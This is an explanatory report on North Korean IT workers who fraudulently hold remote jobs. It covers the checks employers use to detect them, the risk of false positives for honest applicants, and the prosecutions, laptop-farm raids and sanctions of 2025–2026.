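The FBI recommends that employers keep images from the interview and compare them with the person who appears in later meetings, to detect stand-ins. A worker who used a stand-in then has to keep hiring the same one for those meetings, which costs more and involves someone who could talk to investigators.

Some employers have gone back to meeting applicants or new staff in person. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in August 2025 that the company had responded to North Korean applicants by requiring new staff to attend orientation in the United States. Staff with access to sensitive systems also had to be US citizens and give fingerprints. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in June 2025 that the company would hold at least one interview round in person, but Google was concerned about candidates who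 cheat with AI. The return of in-person interviews is therefore only partly a response to North Korea.

The FBI's July 2025 notice recommended in-person drug tests or fingerprinting where possible. By October 2026, the FBI was reporting that the IT workers were paying Americans to complete urine tests and submit fingerprints. Meeting a candidate is probably still the strongest check before hiring, because one facilitator can plausibly appear in person under only a few names. But a meeting confirms only that someone came, so the employer must also make sure the same person does the work.

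### Checks after the hire

CrowdStrike next recommends that, after shipping a laptop, employers look for attempts to hide its location or get around its security software, and check what is plugged into it. CrowdStrike sells software for this kind of monitoring, so it has an interest in recommending it, but independent cases support the advice.

Location checks work when the worker connects through a known privacy service, but they would not flag a laptop on a home internet connection in the right city. The three accounts at the Australian organization repeatedly signed in through Astrill VPN, which other researchers had already linked to North Korean workers. Many honest employees use VPNs too, so Huntress also examined working hours. Less than half of each account's activity fell within expected business hours, and activity peaked at midnight UTC, which is 9 a.m. in North Korea. That is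 also 8 a.m. in China and mid-morning in Sydney, so the peak alone would fit an honest employee in any of the three countries.

Hardware provided clearer evidence in August 2026, when another security supplier warned a financial services company about a new employee. Huntress reconstructed what had happened to the employee's laptop. It probably reached its first address on July 27. Four days later it connected to a travel router, which suggests that someone was moving it again, and then to a home wireless network. Just over four hours after it joined that network, someone attached a PiKVM remote-control device. The user then tested the sound and microphone, and a few days later looked up the laptop's public internet address minutes before a Zoom meeting. The company already had doubts because the employee was reluctant to appear on camera and refused to show the room.

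The same laptop had a capture card, which feeds video from another source into a call as if it came from a webcam. Huntress searched its other clients' computers for the same two devices together and found the fifth suspected worker, in a sales and marketing job, 13 days after the account was set up. Neither device alone is strong evidence, and capture cards are common among people who stream video.

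Workers are adapting to this check as well. *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that the group had altered device identifiers since May 2026 to make a capture card look like a webcam. CrowdStrike also found the same disguised device in use across several jobs, which lets investigators link those jobs. The FBI found that some workers avoid attaching a remote-control device by using a second laptop to operate the employer's.

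CrowdStrike advises employers to monitor messages for unusual translation activity and for one person running several accounts at once. This is probably the weakest of the six recommendations, because a worker can translate on a separate computer that the employer never sees, and honest employees translate messages too. The suspected worker in sales had browser extensions for English translation and pronunciation, but these were meaningful evidence only in combination with the altered documents and the hardware.

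Training staff to notice when something doesn't fit is harder to evade by switching to a new device or program. In three of Huntress' five cases, the employer became suspicious first. In the fourth, another supplier raised the warning, and Huntress found the fifth through its own search. Five cases are too few to establish a rate, and because Huntress investigates suspicions for clients, it will see many cases that began with the client. The cases do suggest that training should extend beyond software teams, because some of the fraudulent workers had jobs in healthcare and sales.

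### The cost to honest applicants

The FBI warned in October 2026 that aggressive controls carry "unusually high risks of generating false positives" and could harm legitimate employees and exclude qualified applicants. It advised against relying on lists of banned names. A name on such a list may belong to an American whose identity a worker stole, and that person could then lose job offers.

Even an accurate check produces many false alarms when few applicants are North Korean. Suppose that 1 applicant in 1,000 is, and that a check flags 90% of those workers and 2% of everyone else. Among 100,000 applicants, it would flag 90 North Korean workers and about 2,000 other people, so about 96% of those flagged would be innocent. The real rates are unknown, but this problem is why the FBI recommends combining several weak signs before acting on them, an approach it calls "identity in depth".

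People who secretly hold several remote jobs are especially likely to be suspected of being North Korean IT workers. Okta found that the two groups resemble each other in their working patterns, financial motives, deception and geographic origins. It therefore linked an identity to North Korea only after considering technical signs, behavior and employers' reports together.

People can also come under suspicion because of their language or nationality. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly with allied governments on July 31, lists as a warning sign unnatural phrasing that suggests a poor command of the language of a worker's claimed country. An immigrant who lives in that country legally may write the same way. Neither the FBI nor CrowdStrike has published figures on how many honest applicants these checks exclude,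 or whether they exclude immigrants more often.

Some of the advice also creates legal risk. The October notice mentions requiring a US passport as one way to make the fraud harder, but many people who can lawfully work in the United States, including permanent residents, don't have one. Federal law forbids employers to demand particular work-eligibility documents because of a person's citizenship or national origin. Employers can reduce this risk by applying the same checks to every remote hire.

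### Official warnings

The FBI's notices have changed along with the workers' methods. In January 2025 the bureau focused on stolen data and extortion. In July 2025 it focused on American facilitators, who it said buy and fund web services for the workers, including AI models and background-check programs. Paying for these subscriptions leaves billing records, which give investigators another lead to follow.

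In the July 2026 alert, the governments wrote that workers used "increasingly sophisticated methods, including the integration of AI" to hide their identities and expand. They did not say how much AI had helped. They still listed poor machine translation as a warning sign, but added that language models can now produce convincing profiles in a second language. They also told employers to watch for video that appears manipulated or artificially generated.

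In its October 2026 notice, the FBI concentrated on remote-control tools, forged documents and paid helpers. None of its recommendations for businesses concerns deepfakes or AI-written text. Dozens of North Korean teams were hiring people for a wider range of tasks, and some subcontracted entire jobs to freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India or Nigeria, for a fraction of the salary. Freelancers also filled in applications by hand and attended interviews. The teams would have little reason to pay people if AI could do all this work reliably.

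The workers have also become more threatening. Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* that they have hired Americans to intimidate victim companies and laptop-farm operators in person. An employer that dismisses a suspected worker may therefore need to protect its staff as well as its data.

### Prosecutions and seizures

US prosecutors have focused on the Americans who make the fraud possible. In July 2025 a federal judge sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to 102 months in prison for running a laptop farm at home. According to the Justice Department, she helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 US companies, and the scheme brought in over $17 million.

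On June 30, 2025, the Justice Department announced its largest set of actions up to then. It reported searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and the seizure of 29 financial accounts, 21 websites and about 200 computers. The search total appears to combine the eight places agents searched in October 2024 with the 21 they searched in June 2025. Greig's figure of nearly 30 farms raided in 2025 therefore seems too high.

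Most of the detail came from a Massachusetts case, in which prosecutors alleged that the group had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies. The group allegedly earned more than $5 million and cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other losses. One overseas member allegedly took export-controlled files from a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The 29 accounts held only tens of thousands of dollars, so most of the money had already gone.

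Two New Jersey men at the center of the case, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, ran the operation with other US facilitators from 2021 until October 2024, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The two men and four other facilitators received at least $696,000 in total. In November 2025, the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from four other Americans and a Ukrainian who supplied identities. By October 2026, courts had sentenced several Americans to years in prison for their part in such schemes, according to Greig.

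Prosecutors have also charged the workers themselves. In a Georgia indictment, they accused four North Koreans of stealing about $915,000 in cryptocurrency from two employers. One of the four allegedly altered the code of an employer's smart contracts, the programs that control how cryptocurrency moves, and took about $740,000. All four were still at large when prosecutors announced the case.

In the most recent large operation, in Texas, the FBI searched or took other action at more than 40 residences between September 21 and 25, 2026, and seized about 187 laptops and remote-control devices over the whole operation (Justice Department, 2026). CrowdStrike helped the FBI identify and disrupt the laptop farms (CrowdStrike, 2026). The Justice Department announced the results on October 13, together with an Ohio indictment of 14 people, two of whom it had arrested. That group allegedly earned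 about $3 million from more than 70 companies between 2019 and July 2025.

Some coverage merged the two cases and attributed the $3 million to the Texas farms. The Justice Department presented the cases separately and did not answer when Greig asked whether they were connected.

The figures from successive searches fit the FBI's observation that workers now spread laptops over more homes, so that one raid disrupts fewer jobs.

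| Searches | Places | Devices seized | Average per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 (Chapman) | 1 | More than 90 laptops | More than 90 |
| October 2024 | 8 | More than 70 laptops and remote-control devices | About 9 |
| June 2025 | 21 | About 137 laptops | 6.5 |
| September 2026 | More than 40 | About 187 laptops and remote-control devices | Fewer than 5 |

The averages are rough, since some of the places were only suspected farms and the counts don't all include the same equipment. Chapman's farm was also unusually large. But if the trend is real, the FBI has to search more homes to find the same number of laptops.

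### Sanctions

The Treasury can freeze the US assets of a person or company and forbid Americans to do business with them. A North Korean manager in China may have no US assets, so the practical effect comes mostly from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges that refuse sanctioned customers.

In July 2025 the Treasury sanctioned Song Kum Hyok, a North Korean it accused of using Americans' names, addresses and Social Security numbers to create identities for IT workers. In August it sanctioned Vitaliy Andreyev, a Russian who it said had helped turn nearly $600,000 in cryptocurrency into cash for a North Korean IT company. On March 12, 2026, it sanctioned two entities and six individuals and said the worker schemes had generated nearly $800 million in 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers* (2026).

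A company that pays a North Korean worker may violate sanctions even if the worker deceived it, and the July 2026 alert warned of legal consequences in many countries. This gives companies a reason to check workers more carefully, but it may also make some reluctant to report what they find.

### Whether the response has worked

Most of the people behind the fraud are beyond the reach of US police. Prosecutors charged 28 people in the Massachusetts, Georgia and Ohio cases. Four of them, all Americans, were under arrest or had agreed to plead guilty when prosecutors announced the charges. At least 22 of the others were at large or based in China. North Korea has also sent workers to more countries, recently including Cambodia, Guinea, Nigeria and Tanzania, according to *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker Threat*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research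 institute.

Long prison sentences should discourage Americans who understand what they are joining, since the money the New Jersey group received isn't worth a sentence like Chapman's eight and a half years. But the North Korean workers look for people in financial difficulty and lie to them, for example by claiming to be Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. People who believe such a story won't connect it with North Korean prosecutions, so the FBI's public warnings may prevent more of this recruitment than prison sentences do.

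CrowdStrike expected the Texas raids to have little lasting effect, writing that disrupting a laptop farm would probably have "a limited impact" on the group, mostly in the area where the raid took place. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Otto that each seizure nevertheless "raises the cost of doing business for North Korea". A team can replace its laptops and facilitators, but it has to pay for them and may lose several salaries while it does.

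In its 2026 Threat Hunting Report, CrowdStrike described North Korean groups as undeterred. Its count of insider cases was 36% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, despite the raids and guilty pleas in between, although better detection could explain some of the rise. In *북한인인 줄도 몰랐다*, the Korean journalist 설 (2026) reports that an FBI official told a conference in Washington that the bureau had found a North Korean remote worker doing work for the federal government in July 2026. The official did not name the agency. A Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives have since introduced a bill against the fraud.

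Enforcement appears to have made the fraud more expensive. The FBI attributes the growing use of paid facilitators partly to better detection and law enforcement. Smaller laptop farms require more hosts for the same number of jobs, and freelancers take another share of the salary. However, the FBI also found that paying helpers lets workers hold more jobs at once, which could offset the expense.

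Revenue would be the best test, but the official estimates are too inconsistent to show a trend. The Treasury's figure is nearly $800 million for 2024 alone, while the FBI estimate that Fortune reported runs from hundreds of millions to $1 billion over five years. The Treasury's figure predates most of the raids, and the Treasury has not published a comparable one for 2025. Of the seizures the Justice Department listed in June 2025, the largest aimed specifically at the workers' earnings was a claim for $7.74 million, less than 1% of the Treasury's 2024 figure.
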